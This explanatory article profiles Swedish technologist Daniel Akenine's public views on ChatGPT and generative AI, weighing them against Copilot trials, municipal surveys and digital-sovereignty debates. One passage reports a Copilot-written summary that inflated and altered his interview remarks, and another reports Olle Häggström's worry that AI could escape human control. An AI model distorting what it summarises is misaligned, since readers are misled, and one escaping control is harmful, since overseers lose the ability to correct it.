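# Daniel Akenine on ChatGPT and generative AI in Swedish media

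## Who Daniel Akenine is and where he has spoken about generative AI

Daniel Akenine (born 1974) is a Swedish technologist and author. He has been Microsoft's National Technology Officer in Sweden since 2008, a post that covers technology's effects on the country and its institutions. Much of his public speaking in recent years has been about generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Since then, Akenine has discussed generative AI at a business school, on podcasts, at industry events and in a book.

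Akenine is an engineer with long experience of large computer systems, and he works for a company that sells generative AI to the kinds of organisation he addresses. Both facts affect how far a listener should rely on him.

### Career and posts

Akenine studied engineering physics at Lund University, along with some economics and law. He then joined a research group at Karolinska Institutet, the medical university in Stockholm, which worked on mathematical models of the human brain, before moving into software. DatacenterDynamics' *Daniel Akenine*, a short speaker biography, lists jobs as developer and architect at the stock exchange company Nasdaq OMX and as lead architect of one of Europe's largest credit management systems. At Nasdaq he developed SecureLog, a cryptographic method for protecting digital logs from tampering. In 2007 he co-founded a Swedish association for IT architects,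 who design how an organisation's computer systems fit together, and he later chaired it.

Event organisers often introduce Akenine as a former neuroscientist. This is accurate but can mislead, because modelling the brain is different work from building a chatbot, even if some of the mathematics overlaps. His public biographies list no research on language models, so his authority on ChatGPT is that of a well-trained generalist who has spent decades around large systems.

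At Microsoft, Akenine works on technology's long-term effects on society and the economy. A slide from his lecture *AI, kvantdatorer och teknikförstärkta människor* ("AI, quantum computers and technology-enhanced people") gives his title as *teknikchef*, or head of technology. It also mentions teaching at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, a seat in an international standards group for cloud computing, and part-time work as a novelist and non-fiction writer.

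Akenine's writing led him to AI well before ChatGPT was released. His 2014 thriller, *11 Grams of Truth*, follows a man who uses big data, psychology and machine learning to steer the world towards a future he has chosen. A non-fiction book, *Humans and AI*, followed in 2018.

In July 2019 Anders Ygeman, then minister for energy and digitalisation, appointed Akenine to the Digitalisation Council (Digitaliseringsrådet), which advises the Swedish government on digital policy but does not make decisions. The announcement appears in Infrastrukturdepartementet's *Energi- och digitaliseringsminister Anders Ygeman pressmeddelanden 2019 2021*, a collection of ministry press releases. The other new members included Spotify's head of research and the director-general of Digg, the national agency for digital government. A trade union leader and the head of the innovation agency Vinnova were already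 members, and Ygeman became the council's chair.

Akenine's term on the council ended in 2023, so it overlapped with at least the first weeks of ChatGPT. In May 2023 the government extended the council's work to the end of 2026. The decision, Regeringen's *Fortsatt arbete för Digitaliseringsrådet* (2023), cites an evaluation by the state agency Statskontoret, which found that the council had improved the government's ability to carry out its digital policy. That finding covers the council as a whole, not individual members. The new council first met on 26 June 2023 and included representatives of Google and Ericsson, according to Stockholm School of Economics' *SSE professor Magnus Mähring joins Sweden's new Digitalization Council*. Microsoft was therefore not the only technology company to have had a representative on the council.

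The Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences (IVA) elected Akenine to its Information Technology Division as one of 40 new fellows. WASP (2023), a large Swedish research programme in AI and autonomous systems, dated the election to 7 December 2023. The academy has around 1,300 fellows, chosen from business as well as research. In the same round, Akenine's division elected Ludvig Strigeus, a programmer central to building Spotify, and other divisions elected the heads of AstraZeneca in Sweden and of the steelmaker SSAB. Election is a sign of high standing in Swedish technology, but it is not an assessment of a fellow's research into AI.

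### How a large language model works

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In Uppsala University's interview *The AI tool quickly became good at Swedish* (2023), Joakim Nivre, a professor of computational linguistics, traced the idea back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon saw that the difficulty of guessing the next word measures how much information a text holds. After the words "The Swedish parliament meets in", a model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, perhaps 0.90 to "Stockholm" and 0.001 to "Gothenburg" (the figures are invented, and real models work with fragments of words as well as whole ones). If the training text continues with "Stockholm", the model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. The penalty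 is about 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.90 and would be about 3.3 bits for 0.10. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, its internal numbers, so that the right word becomes slightly more probable next time. In the version of the interview published by the European university network ENLIGHT, Nivre put the scale at billions of parameters and perhaps trillions of words. To write a text, the program picks a word according to the probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the prediction again.

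A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with three more, because lists of questions are common in its training data. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. For a chatbot, these examples are requests paired with good answers. People also compare several answers to the same request, and developers use those preferences to make the better kind of answer more likely. The model still predicts text after this training, but the most likely text is now a helpful reply.

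Fluent answers can be false because this procedure does not distinguish plausible words from true ones. If someone asks for the first head teacher of a small village school, the name may never have appeared in the training text. The model still has to assign probabilities, common Swedish surnames score well, and it can answer "Andersson" as confidently as it would answer "Stockholm". Developers have made such errors rarer, for instance by connecting chatbots to web search and training them to admit ignorance, but readers still cannot detect an error from the prose alone. For *Vem är det som svarar?* (2023) ("Who is it that answers?"), the Swedish agency Digg asked ChatGPT questions of varying difficulty about Sweden's digitalisation. Its staff found several areas in need of improvement, and they raised the need for source criticism and the habit of treating the program as a person. They tested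 the version available before GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, so their results describe early 2023 and not today's systems. The habit they noticed is deep-rooted. Nivre (2023), in a lecture to the Swedish academy of letters, described conversation in human language as the way a machine can show intelligence and the way people can test what it knows, and a listener with that expectation will easily mistake good Swedish for knowledge.

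### Microsoft's commercial interest

Microsoft earns money when Swedish organisations adopt generative AI. It has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and it sells Copilot, its name for the AI assistants in products such as Word, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft (2024) presented Copilot to Swedish customers at a Stockholm event on 8 May that year and promoted generative AI as a change to "every role and function". Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced in November that the company also has its own models to sell, so its interest no longer depends on OpenAI alone.

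AFP's *Microsoft to invest $3.2 bn in AI in Sweden* (2024) reported that Microsoft planned to spend 33.7 billion kronor over two years on cloud and AI infrastructure in Sweden, its largest investment there. The plan included more capacity at its three Swedish data centres and AI training for 250,000 people by 2027. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, presented it at a press conference with the prime minister, Ulf Kristersson. In July 2026, Staunstrup (2026), in *Microsoft satsar 24 miljarder* ("Microsoft invests 24 billion"), described another venture, for which Sweden may become a key market. It is meant to help companies that have spent heavily on AI without seeing a return.

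The Swedish state is also a customer of Akenine's employer, and possibly a growing one. According to Computerworld's *Sverige forbyder statsligt ansatte at bruge Claude og ChatGPT* (2026), a Danish news item from October, Sweden is barring state employees from using ChatGPT and Claude, a rival chatbot made by Anthropic, and telling them to use Copilot. Such a switch moves users to his employer's product.

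Sweden has had other AI suppliers, including domestic ones. When ChatGPT appeared, Nivre was already building Swedish language models with the national AI centre AI Sweden and the research institute RISE. The University of Gothenburg's *Language models with a human touch* names two Swedish models, AI Sweden's GPT-SW3 and the National Library's Bert. A Microsoft officer who encourages Swedes to use AI is therefore encouraging a market in which his company competes.

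Akenine does not hide his connection to Microsoft. The event programmes, podcast pages and interview that record his appearances all give his job title there. The connection does not make his claims untrue, but his claims about how useful the products are, or how urgently Sweden needs them, need support from people with no commercial interest in them.

### Appearances since ChatGPT's release

Akenine's own words survive, in print or audio, for some of his appearances. For others, the only record is an organiser's advance notice, which gives the topic but not his opinion of it. A podcast host's summary does report the conversation, but in the host's words and with the host's choice of highlights. The sources for the appearances below are organisers, podcasts, a consultancy's website and his own book, not newspapers or broadcasters.

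- 25 January 2023: a one-hour lunchtime talk, "Do we want the future we are inventing?", eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech talk* (2023) is an event entry with the questions he took up, and without his answers.
- 3 April 2023: a podcast episode of 29 minutes on AI in Microsoft's products, AI-podden's *Enhancing software with AI* (2023). It left a recording and a host's summary.
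- 1 June 2023: "The future and opportunities of AI", a 20-minute talk at Microsoft's Stockholm office. It left a programme entry, Microsoft Sweden's *Digital Transformation*.
- 2023, on a Thursday morning: a talk on data centres and digital sovereignty, meaning control over the data and computer systems on which a country or organisation depends. He shared the session with Asbjörn Ejsing, who leads Microsoft's data centre work in Sweden. Swetugg's *Azure Sweden and Microsoft cloud for sovereignty* (2023) is the conference's programme entry.
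- 2023: *Humans and AI – Five Years Later*, the sequel to his 2018 book, in his own words.
- Undated, but after his election to the academy in December 2023: a written interview of three questions and answers, in his own words. The interviewer was Berg Gorgén, in *Opportunities are everywhere*, a consultant at the firm New Republic, and she began with a conference that Microsoft had just held on AI in the national interest.
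- Undated: an episode of Tech Royale, a podcast from the IT consultancy HiQ. HiQ's *AI, Resilience, and the Next Phase of Digitalization* is the host's summary.

The June 2023 talk had the most political setting of these. Sweden held the presidency of the Council of the European Union that spring, and the government marked it with a conference on deep tech, a term for companies that build on new science or engineering. Microsoft arranged a morning programme as an official side event. According to the invitation page, Microsoft's *Digital Transformation*, it would cover ethics and regulation as well as business. The event was by invitation only, was held in English and lasted two hours, including coffee. Eva Hamilton, a former head of the public broadcaster SVT, moderated. Akenine spoke first, after the welcome. Luka Crnkovic-Friis, head of AI at the games company King, then spoke about the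 difficulties that deep tech companies face in Europe. A panel on AI policy followed, with Maria Stockhaus of the Moderate Party and Niels Paarup-Petersen of the Centre Party, their parties' spokespeople on digitalisation, and Mikael Ljungblom from AI Sweden. A second panel, on innovation, included Hedvig Kjellström, a professor of robotics at KTH.

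## What he says generative AI can do, and where he sees limits

The closest thing to a baseline for Akenine's views on generative AI is a lecture on AI in general that he gave for Energiforsk, a research organisation for the Swedish energy sector. He introduced himself as a member of the Digitalisation Council, so the lecture dates from between July 2019 and 2023. It probably came before ChatGPT, because he listed conversational interfaces among the technical trends of the day but named no chatbot or language model.

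He expected algorithms to advise people on their health, money and relationships, and people to merge with digital technology through smart glasses, contact lenses or brain implants. He thought gene editing and a better understanding of how cells age might double human lifespans. He wrote that none of this had to be far off. He gave no dates, so nobody can judge whether these predictions were right, but they show that his optimism did not depend on chatbots.

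On another slide he asked in what way people are smarter than machines. He answered that people can turn what they see and experience into a rich understanding of the world and apply it to the problems around them. He did not think their advantage lay in remembering facts or spotting statistical patterns. Developers train language models on such patterns, so ChatGPT soon made this distinction harder to maintain.

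### Office work

In April 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Akenine appeared on AI-podden to discuss new AI features in Microsoft's software and the company's plans for OpenAI's recent work. In the episode summary, the host highlighted two tools. One would turn a meeting recording into notes and a summary, and the other would help sales staff track sales and improve their relationships with customers. Microsoft had not yet rolled out the meeting tool, so this was a preview. In his later interviews, too, Akenine describes what AI does for its users rather than how a language model produces an answer.

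Microsoft's promotional magazine *The power to do more for more people* describes some early Swedish experience with generative AI and includes an interview with Akenine. It probably came out in early summer 2024, because it offers help with speeches for weddings "this summer" and reports the Swedish investment that Microsoft announced on 3 June 2024 (Government of Sweden, *Prime Minister took part in press conference on AI investment in Sweden*, 2024).

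The magazine reported that Region Västerbotten, the health authority around Umeå, had "freed up 400,000 hours". The magazine credited AI in its headline, but Erik Vallgren, the region's chief digital officer, credited its "data-driven applications", a wider category. One of the region's tools, a staff chatbot called Digge, had been running for four years and was only later upgraded with OpenAI's technology. The 400,000 hours therefore can't be used to measure the effect of generative AI. Vallgren also acknowledged that subject experts used to have full control over Digge's content but now mostly check and test it, so the region can no longer guarantee that every answer is correct. Växjö Municipality, which had used Copilot since the start of 2024, told the magazine that staff used it widely and found it helpful, but that the municipality had not yet measured any concrete results.

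University West, in western Sweden, has since tried Copilot more systematically. Its *Evaluation of Copilot O365* (2025), by a unit called Akademus, covers six pilot rounds with a total of 48 employees between November 2024 and June 2025. Participants began with a workshop, used the paid version in their own work, noted their experiences every week and gave an interview at the end. Akademus wanted to know whether the tool was useful, in which programs it made the most difference, and whether people already needed to know Microsoft's software well.

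Copilot worked best in Word and Outlook. Participants saved time by having it summarise email threads, check their language, translate and rephrase. In PowerPoint it quickly produced a first draft of a presentation, but the material was often flat and needed reworking. In Excel it disappointed them on both data analysis and formulas. Many had also used ChatGPT and thought its language was often better. Copilot's advantage was being built into the programs they already used.

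Employees with settled habits in Office gained the most. Copilot distracted some of the others, and more than a third said they had not had time to test it as much as they wanted, partly because they lacked ideas or were unsure how to word a request. Four weeks was too short for new routines to form. University West recommended offering licences selectively for now, to employees who regularly use Microsoft's software and have a concrete need, and tying each licence to a short training package. The pilot is a good guide to where Copilot helps, but 48 people's descriptions of their own experience are a poor measure of how much it helps.

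A larger British trial had less favourable results. The Department for Business and Trade's *Microsoft 365 Copilot pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences given to staff from October to December 2024. About 70% of the recipients were volunteers, and the department chose the rest at random. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, about 300 participants agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data. Copilot showed promise for writing emails and summarising meetings and reports, but the quality and accuracy of its output varied significantly between tasks. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported that most users saved some time, with the largest savings on written work. Other tasks took longer with Copilot, and the evaluators found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity.

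The British result gives some support to what Akenine described on the podcast, since meeting summaries were among the tasks where Copilot did well. It gives much weaker support to any claim that Copilot increases output, because an official who saves ten minutes on an email may spend them correcting a slide. However, the Department for Business and Trade did not measure what would have happened without Copilot, so its evaluation could have missed a real gain.

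### From single tasks to whole jobs

In his interview for the Microsoft magazine, Akenine said large investments were going into agents, AI systems that carry out several steps of a job by themselves. He gave the example of a trip to Paris. The user asks for the five most interesting sights, and the system picks them to suit the user's interests, books and pays for the tickets, reserves the hotel and flights, and draws up an agenda. He said "we're fairly close" to such systems. He expected government agencies, healthcare, the police and industry to use them for more complex tasks, and called this "the next really big productivity gain".

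Beside the interview, the magazine printed a Copilot summary that went further than he had. In the summary, agents "will revolutionize workflows" in the same sectors, and his phrase "fairly close" is missing. His remark that today's AI systems use a great deal of energy is replaced by a line about research into systems that use less. These are not gross errors, but a reader of AI-written meeting notes would want to catch changes like them.

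One test of the claim about agents is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), in October of that year, the best agent scored 2.5%. Akenine's interview was more than a year earlier, so agents were then much further from doing whole jobs to a professional standard than "fairly close" might suggest, although booking a holiday is easier than most paid projects. By November 2026 the figure was 41.3%, which Anthropic (2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* for its model Claude Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting. Akenine was right about the direction, and the change was fast once it began. Agents still fall short on more than half of the projects,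 however, and while a freelance client can reject bad work, a person whose benefit claim or police report an agent has handled badly may not know that anything went wrong.

### Data and machines

Akenine described AI's uses more broadly when Berg Gorgén asked him where the greatest opportunities lay. He named automating work that people already do and doing tasks that people are bad at, such as processing large amounts of data. He added controlling physical systems, for instance in transport and energy and, "in the future", robots.

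Only the first of these is mainly a claim about tools like ChatGPT. An AI system that balances a power grid or routes trains doesn't need to generate text, and engineers may build it quite differently from a chatbot. Success with chatbots is therefore weak evidence that AI will succeed at those tasks, and vice versa. Akenine spoke of "AI" throughout, as most people do, so a listener could easily take the whole list as a description of what ChatGPT's successors will do.

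The claim about data has strong support from science. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives a good example in his September 2023 afterword to a new edition of Fri Tanke's *Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking machines"). Biologists had long struggled to work out a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and success with a single protein often counted as a major advance. In 2022 Google's subsidiary DeepMind published shapes predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system that is not a chatbot, for more than 200 million sequences, including practically every protein then known.

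Häggström's account also supports Akenine's decision to put robots in the future. In the first edition, in 2021, Häggström still leaned towards the old view that AI and robots would threaten manual jobs first and intellectual or artistic ones much later. Two years later he thought language models had partly reversed that order. He said robotics was advancing more slowly, and that a plumber or carpenter was probably safer in the coming years than a lawyer or copywriter. He added that how much office workers gained would depend on the content of the job and on the worker's inclination and aptitude. Staff at University West later reported much the same.

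### Where he sees limits

As early as January 2023, Akenine discussed at the Stockholm School of Economics how algorithms, AI and automation can change the future, where the limits are, whether there are moral considerations, and whether people want the future they are inventing. His answers are not on record.

The essay collection *Människor och AI – fem år senare* ("Humans and AI – Five Years Later"), by Akenine, Stier and colleagues, deals with similar questions. Its nine authors include lawyers, sociologists and technologists. According to the publisher's description, they consider whether AI that can think for itself has come closer, whether people now understand better how to control the development, and what would happen if a machine could predict the future correctly. They also ask whether the reader's next boss might be an algorithm, and whether that might be rather nice. The description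 does not match essays to authors, so neither the worry about control nor the joke about the boss can safely be attributed to Akenine.

Akenine answers this most clearly in the Energiforsk lecture, where he contrasted a dystopian scenario with a utopian one. In the dystopia, companies use AI to maximise profit and productivity and ignore new social divisions and the loss of privacy. Unsuitable data makes services work worse for some groups than for others. Armies use cheap AI weapons to kill as many people as possible, and the threshold for using them falls. AI is a black box, so nobody can explain or challenge its results, and nobody has to answer for the consequences.

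The utopia largely reverses these points. AI gives people more freedom and more time for things they never get round to, and it does not discriminate. People understand how algorithms reach decisions and when the algorithms are likely to have trouble deciding correctly. Everyone involved, from developer to user, has a clear responsibility for the results. The last two standards are particularly hard for a language model to meet, because no one can read its billions of parameters like a set of rules. Akenine wrote these standards for AI in general, and he does not discuss in his later interviews whether Copilot or ChatGPT meets them.

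In the Microsoft magazine he named energy use as one practical limit of current systems. He called them "very energy-intensive" and pointed to a move towards less advanced systems that need significantly less energy and are still good enough for the job. He gave no figures. The argument is reasonable for a task like summarising an email, where the most capable model is often more than the user needs. It is harder to reconcile with his hopes for agents, which take many steps to complete one request.

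Häggström's worry is much larger. In the 2023 afterword, he wrote that AI could be expected to transform society within a decade or two, perhaps sooner, and that the consequences could be almost limitlessly good or could be the extinction of humanity. He based this on the pace of progress. OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and was far better at staying coherent, and GPT-4 was better still. Most of the gain had come from more computing power and data, not from building human ways of thinking into the machine. Häggström therefore found it much more credible than before that further scaling could lead to AI that develops technology without human involvement, though he acknowledged that it remained to be seen how far scaling would work.

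He also thought competition made the danger worse. Companies racing to be first to market may cut back on safety work, and he did not believe OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic were immune, despite their stated commitment to safety.

Akenine and Häggström disagree most directly about understanding, which Akenine had said separates people from machines. Häggström pointed to an experiment by researchers at Microsoft, Akenine's employer, who asked GPT-4 to prove in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Because the proof had to rhyme, GPT-4 could not simply repeat one from its training data, and it produced a poem that followed Euclid's argument. Häggström saw signs of what might deserve to be called real understanding, though he called the point controversial and acknowledged that the researchers might have chosen examples that made the model look good. The poem makes Akenine's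 distinction harder to state with confidence, although one example doesn't settle the question.

Akenine and Häggström also differ over what could go wrong. In Akenine's dystopia, people cause the harm by using AI greedily, carelessly or in war, and his remedy is to hold someone accountable for the result. This works only as long as people control the systems, and Häggström doubted that they could count on staying in control. In the lecture and the interviews, Akenine does not discuss human extinction, AI that develops technology without people, or the race between the AI companies, one of which his employer has helped to finance.

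## His advice to Swedish companies, public bodies and schools

Akenine gave his most direct advice when Berg Gorgén asked him what a "Swedish AI miracle" would require. He called the question "a bit tricky" because different parts of society have different needs. He said an AI start-up needs capital, data and expertise, while a large established company needs internal control and governance of AI. For the public sector, he said, the issue might be how to fund shared AI systems. His known interviews and talks contain no advice to schools.

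He did not elaborate, but the division makes sense. A start-up that wants to fine-tune a model for insurance claims needs thousands of real claims, which the insurers own, and engineers that richer companies also want. An insurer has the claims and the money, but its problem is that hundreds of employees may paste customers' details into a chatbot before anyone has decided whether to allow it. Governance means deciding which tools staff can use and with what data, who checks the output, and who is responsible for mistakes. This fits the call for clear responsibility in his Energiforsk lecture.

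Incentives are part of the public sector's problem. Sweden has 290 municipalities, which run services such as schools, childcare and elderly care. If each buys its own tool for summarising conversations between social workers and clients, each must do its own legal review and testing. One shared system would avoid much of that work, but no single municipality has much reason to pay for something that 289 others will use. Akenine raised this funding problem but did not propose a solution.

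The AI Commission, which the government appointed in December 2023, did propose one. It delivered a national roadmap in November 2024, seven months early, with 75 proposals that would cost about 16.7 billion kronor over ten years, according to the City of Gothenburg's draft response, *Remiss från Finansdepartementet* (2025). One proposal is an "AI workshop" (*AI-verkstad*) to help public bodies introduce AI. It would cost 2,145 million kronor over its first five years, after which users would pay fees based on their size. The government included money for the workshop in its spring budget for 2025.

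The technology industry wants the workshop to be narrower. In *Long-term strong digitization and AI development require the public sector to be* (2025), the trade body TechSverige welcomed a workshop that would strengthen public bodies' legal and purchasing skills and coordinate their work. It opposed one that would build digital services companies could already supply. TechSverige's members would lose business to a state supplier, but that doesn't weaken the case for better purchasing skills. Akenine's remark fits either kind of workshop, since the state could build a "shared AI system" or buy one from a company like Microsoft.

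### Whether Sweden should centralise more

Akenine ended his answer by saying that Sweden has traditionally organised itself as a decentralised society but is "perhaps not optimised for innovation and AI", where "more centralised control may be needed". He did not say what this control should cover.

Swedish authorities had described similar problems. In *Ett samhälle i förändring* ("A society in change", 2024), the agency Digg observed that Sweden's public sector was early to offer digital services but had developed them separately, so the services do not fit together and public bodies cannot exchange data. One reason, according to Digg, is that the state follows up and rewards each body for its own results. An agency that spends money on making its data usable by others therefore gets little credit for it.

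According to Göteborgs Stad, the AI Commission argued that the Swedish principle of taking decisions close to the people affected had left each organisation to work out AI for itself. Many became cautious, and some avoided the technology for fear of doing something wrong. The Commission considered political leadership one of the greatest challenges for Swedish AI and said that Sweden was falling behind other countries.

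Akenine argues that Sweden is behind and that decentralisation is a reason. Much of the Swedish evidence concerns municipalities, and it fits the second claim better than the first.

Akavia, a trade union for graduates in fields such as law, economics and IT, surveyed all 290 municipalities between September and November 2025, and 170 replied. Nitzelius, Birath and Vernberg (2026), in *AI i kommunens tjänst* ("AI in the municipality's service"), found that all 170 used AI. In 34%, only a few individuals used it, in 40% certain parts of the organisation did, and in 25% all parts did to some extent. None said that AI was part of everything it did. The municipalities most commonly used AI to translate, take meeting notes and produce images, video, music or voice. About 78% used it in administration and personnel and 65% in education and schools, but only 35% in social services and 32% in health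 and care.

Rules and training lagged behind the use of AI. Only 23% of the municipalities had an AI strategy, meaning a document that sets out how and why the municipality will or won't use AI, and 47% had a policy or guidelines for staff. Just 7% had trained all their employees, while another 39% had trained only certain groups, such as managers and specialists. Many public bodies therefore also lack the governance that Akenine recommends to large companies.

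Size made a large difference:

| Municipality's population | AI used to some extent in all parts | Has an AI strategy | Has a policy or guidelines | No training given or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 or fewer | 14% | 12% | 33% | 24% |
| 15,000 to 50,000 | 28% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| 50,000 or more | 40% | 41% | 71% | 0% |

This is roughly the pattern to expect if decentralisation slows AI adoption, because a small municipality has to interpret the same laws as a large one with far fewer people. But small organisations adopt many technologies late in centralised countries too, and Nitzelius and colleagues compared Swedish municipalities only with each other, so their figures can't show that Sweden is behind other countries. Municipalities with something to report may also have been more willing to answer. The survey's definition of AI included speech recognition and image analysis,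 so the finding that all respondents use AI is weak evidence about their use of ChatGPT in particular.

*Lärdomar från Kraftsamlingen* ("Lessons from the joint effort"), by the national centre AI Sweden, looks more closely at why municipal projects succeed or stall. It begins with a count from autumn 2024, which found 1,008 AI initiatives in 263 of the 290 municipalities, or nearly four for each active municipality. Decentralisation has therefore not stopped municipalities from starting AI projects.

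Students at the University of Gothenburg then interviewed 30 people from municipalities with projects in a support programme that AI Sweden runs with the innovation agency Vinnova. When they began, almost all the municipalities lacked the skills to understand and apply AI. Many struggled to keep their data in order or share it between departments, often because they were unsure what the law allowed. One municipality needed only a few hours to test whether a language model could summarise an invented conversation between a social worker and a client. A pilot with real conversations would be much harder, because the municipality would have to meet demanding legal requirements and show that the tool was reliable.

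A national body could help with the legal questions and with skills, but other obstacles lay within the municipality itself. Interviewees said their leaders had no vision for AI, so departments pursued it separately and nobody knew who had the authority to decide. Money for development went to urgent needs instead, and some employees preferred to keep working as they always had. More central control in Stockholm would not obviously fix these problems, and a municipality whose managers have no plan for AI may make equally poor use of a system that the state provides.

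AI Sweden called for more national coordination, investment in infrastructure, and incentives for municipalities that put effort into AI. It has a stake in that recommendation because it ran the programme it wants the state to build on. It also found that municipalities willing to change a project's goals along the way got better results and learned more than those that stuck to the original plan. This counts against tight control from above, since a national programme with fixed targets could easily remove that freedom.

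Göteborgs Stad took a similar position. It welcomed the AI workshop, wider training and clearer law on sharing data, and asked what funding and legal guidance municipalities could expect from the state. It also wanted municipalities to help develop any national strategy, and criticised the decision to leave proposals for schools out of the Commission's remit. The evidence supports Akenine's point about shared systems well. There is much less support for his suggestion of centralised control, because none of these sources compares Sweden with a more centralised country.

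### What Sweden should use AI for

According to the host's summary in HiQ, Akenine's episode of the HiQ podcast covered how organisations can use digital technology to build new business models and not only to become more efficient. The summary gives no example of such a model. The episode also covered the danger that other countries will overtake Sweden unless it gives AI more weight. It is undated, but it came out after 1 October 2024, when HiQ launched the series with another guest (HiQ, 2024).

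A translation agency that uses a language model to finish the same job in half the time has become more efficient. If it stops charging by the word and sells customers a service that keeps their websites up to date in ten languages, it has changed its business model. Changing the business model is riskier, but efficiency alone may not help the agency for long, because competitors can buy the same tool and lower their prices. The common municipal uses in Akavia's survey, translation and meeting notes, are efficiency measures. A municipality has no business model in this sense. Several of AI Sweden's interviewees warned against introducing AI for its own sake and wanted to start with a problem in schools or care, then ask whether AI was the right solution.

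How much Sweden loses by moving slowly is uncertain. The AI Commission estimated that broad and effective use of generative AI could raise Sweden's GDP by about 9% within ten years, and that AI could save the public sector up to 140 billion kronor a year, or about 5% of public spending. At that rate, about six weeks of savings would cover the cost of all 75 proposals. Göteborgs Stad found it hard to judge how large the benefits would be, because many of the proposals are general and need further investigation, and it could not yet calculate the economic effects on municipalities. The British Copilot trial showed time savings but no clear gain in productivity, which is another reason for caution.

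On 3 June 2024, the day his employer, Microsoft, announced its Swedish investment, Akenine moderated a panel with the company's president, Brad Smith. The other members were Darja Isaksson of Vinnova, Åsa Zetterberg of TechSverige and Martin Svensson of AI Sweden. According to the Stockholm School of Economics' *How will Sweden regain innovation leadership in the AI era?* (2024), Smith said Sweden had not led in developing AI models but could become a leader in using them. He wanted people to demystify AI so that every sector could understand it.

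The panel suggested bringing in skills from fields such as the humanities and economics. The event summary also lists curiosity, venture capital and affordable housing as ways to attract talent. Affordable housing could help start-ups recruit engineers who can't otherwise find a flat in Stockholm. Only the point about venture capital clearly overlaps with what Akenine told Berg Gorgén. He moderated the panel, and the school's account includes no opinions from him.

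Smith's argument has an economic logic, since training a leading model costs more than most Swedish organisations could spend, while a hospital or a steelworks can gain from a model that someone else has trained. His argument also has Sweden buying what Microsoft sells. The Commission partly agreed with the reasoning, since it thought a country of Sweden's size would always depend on the outside world for AI. But the government's spring budget for 2025 also included money to train Swedish language models.

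### Dependence on Microsoft and other suppliers

If Sweden follows this advice and adopts AI faster, it may come to rely more on a few foreign companies. Akenine took up the subject in his 2023 talk with Asbjörn Ejsing. The Swetugg programme entry for the talk described data centres as becoming critical infrastructure as the world depends more on digital services. It listed the questions of whether "we" are ready for the new threats, what digital sovereignty is, and what Microsoft Cloud for Sovereignty is. The talk therefore covered both a public problem and a product that Microsoft sells as an answer to it.

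He returned to the subject in February 2026 in a 44-minute episode of a Microsoft podcast. The episode description in Audible's *Svensk suveränitet i verkligheten* (2026) ("Swedish sovereignty in reality") treats cybersecurity, digital sovereignty and resilience as "three separate legs". Cybersecurity is protection against intrusion, and resilience is the ability to keep working or recover when something fails. The distinction is useful because improving one can weaken another. A municipality that moves its records from a basement server to a large foreign cloud service may be much safer from fire and burglary, and may recover faster after an attack, but it has less control over who can demand the records or switch off the service.

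According to the chapter list, eleven minutes cover Microsoft's resilience commitments and its sovereign cloud products, and five cover what Sweden needs to do. The heading of the five-minute chapter mentions exercises, responsibility and greater transparency. Other chapters cover lessons from Ukraine and how organisations can move or copy their systems in a crisis.

Akenine has also put his name to more detailed advice on digital failure, as one of twelve members of the steering group behind IVA's *Resilient Digital Infrastruktur* (2025). The group takes sole responsibility for the text. He took part in a personal capacity, though Microsoft was one of the eleven funders, as were Ericsson and the defence intelligence agency FRA. *Resilient Digital Infrastruktur* describes digital infrastructure as a stack of layers. Electricity is at the bottom, followed by cables and masts, the equipment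 that carries data, internet access and then services such as email and apps, with laws and regulation over them all. Each layer depends on those beneath it, but a failure higher up can be just as serious. If the payment service is down, a shop can't sell anything even when the cables and mobile networks are working.

The group recommended joint exercises across sectors, because a failure in one may stop another that once managed without computers. It proposed common national requirements for digital services, so that smaller organisations do not each have to write their own. It advised organisations to use cloud services to become more resilient, but to avoid lock-in, where changing supplier becomes so difficult or expensive that the customer stays regardless. The advice on lock-in runs against the interests of large cloud companies, including Microsoft, which makes it more persuasive coming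 from a group that included Akenine. The group also wanted lawmakers to focus less on detailed technical requirements and more on holding organisations to account, which suits suppliers better than the advice on lock-in does.

Critics of the dependence doubt that a supplier's own safeguards are enough. Johan Linåker, a researcher at the Swedish research institute RISE, writes that foreign data laws "cannot be washed away". He names two American laws: the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that an American company controls, even if the company stores it in Sweden, and section 702 of the surveillance law FISA, which covers intelligence gathering on foreigners abroad. He also lists rising licence costs, political ultimatums and sanctions as risks. A data centre in Sweden brings the data closer but does not change the nationality of the company that runs it. Microsoft also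 offers a cloud run by a national partner, which may give more protection, though the partner would still need Microsoft's technology.

The government shares some of this concern. Björn Söder, a member of parliament for the Sweden Democrats, asked whether the minister for civil defence would act to make Sweden independent of the American technology giants. In Försvarsdepartementet's *Svar på fråga 2025/26:806 av Björn Söder (SD) Europeiskt tekniskt oberoende* (2026), the minister replied that Europe's dependence on suppliers from outside the EU affects its competitiveness, innovation and sovereignty, and that the government wants greater Swedish and European digital sovereignty. The state's decision to steer its employees towards Copilot, which Computerworld reported in October 2026, is hard to reconcile with that aim. It also shows a risk in the centralisation Akenine argues for, because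 one central decision can tie a whole workforce to one supplier.

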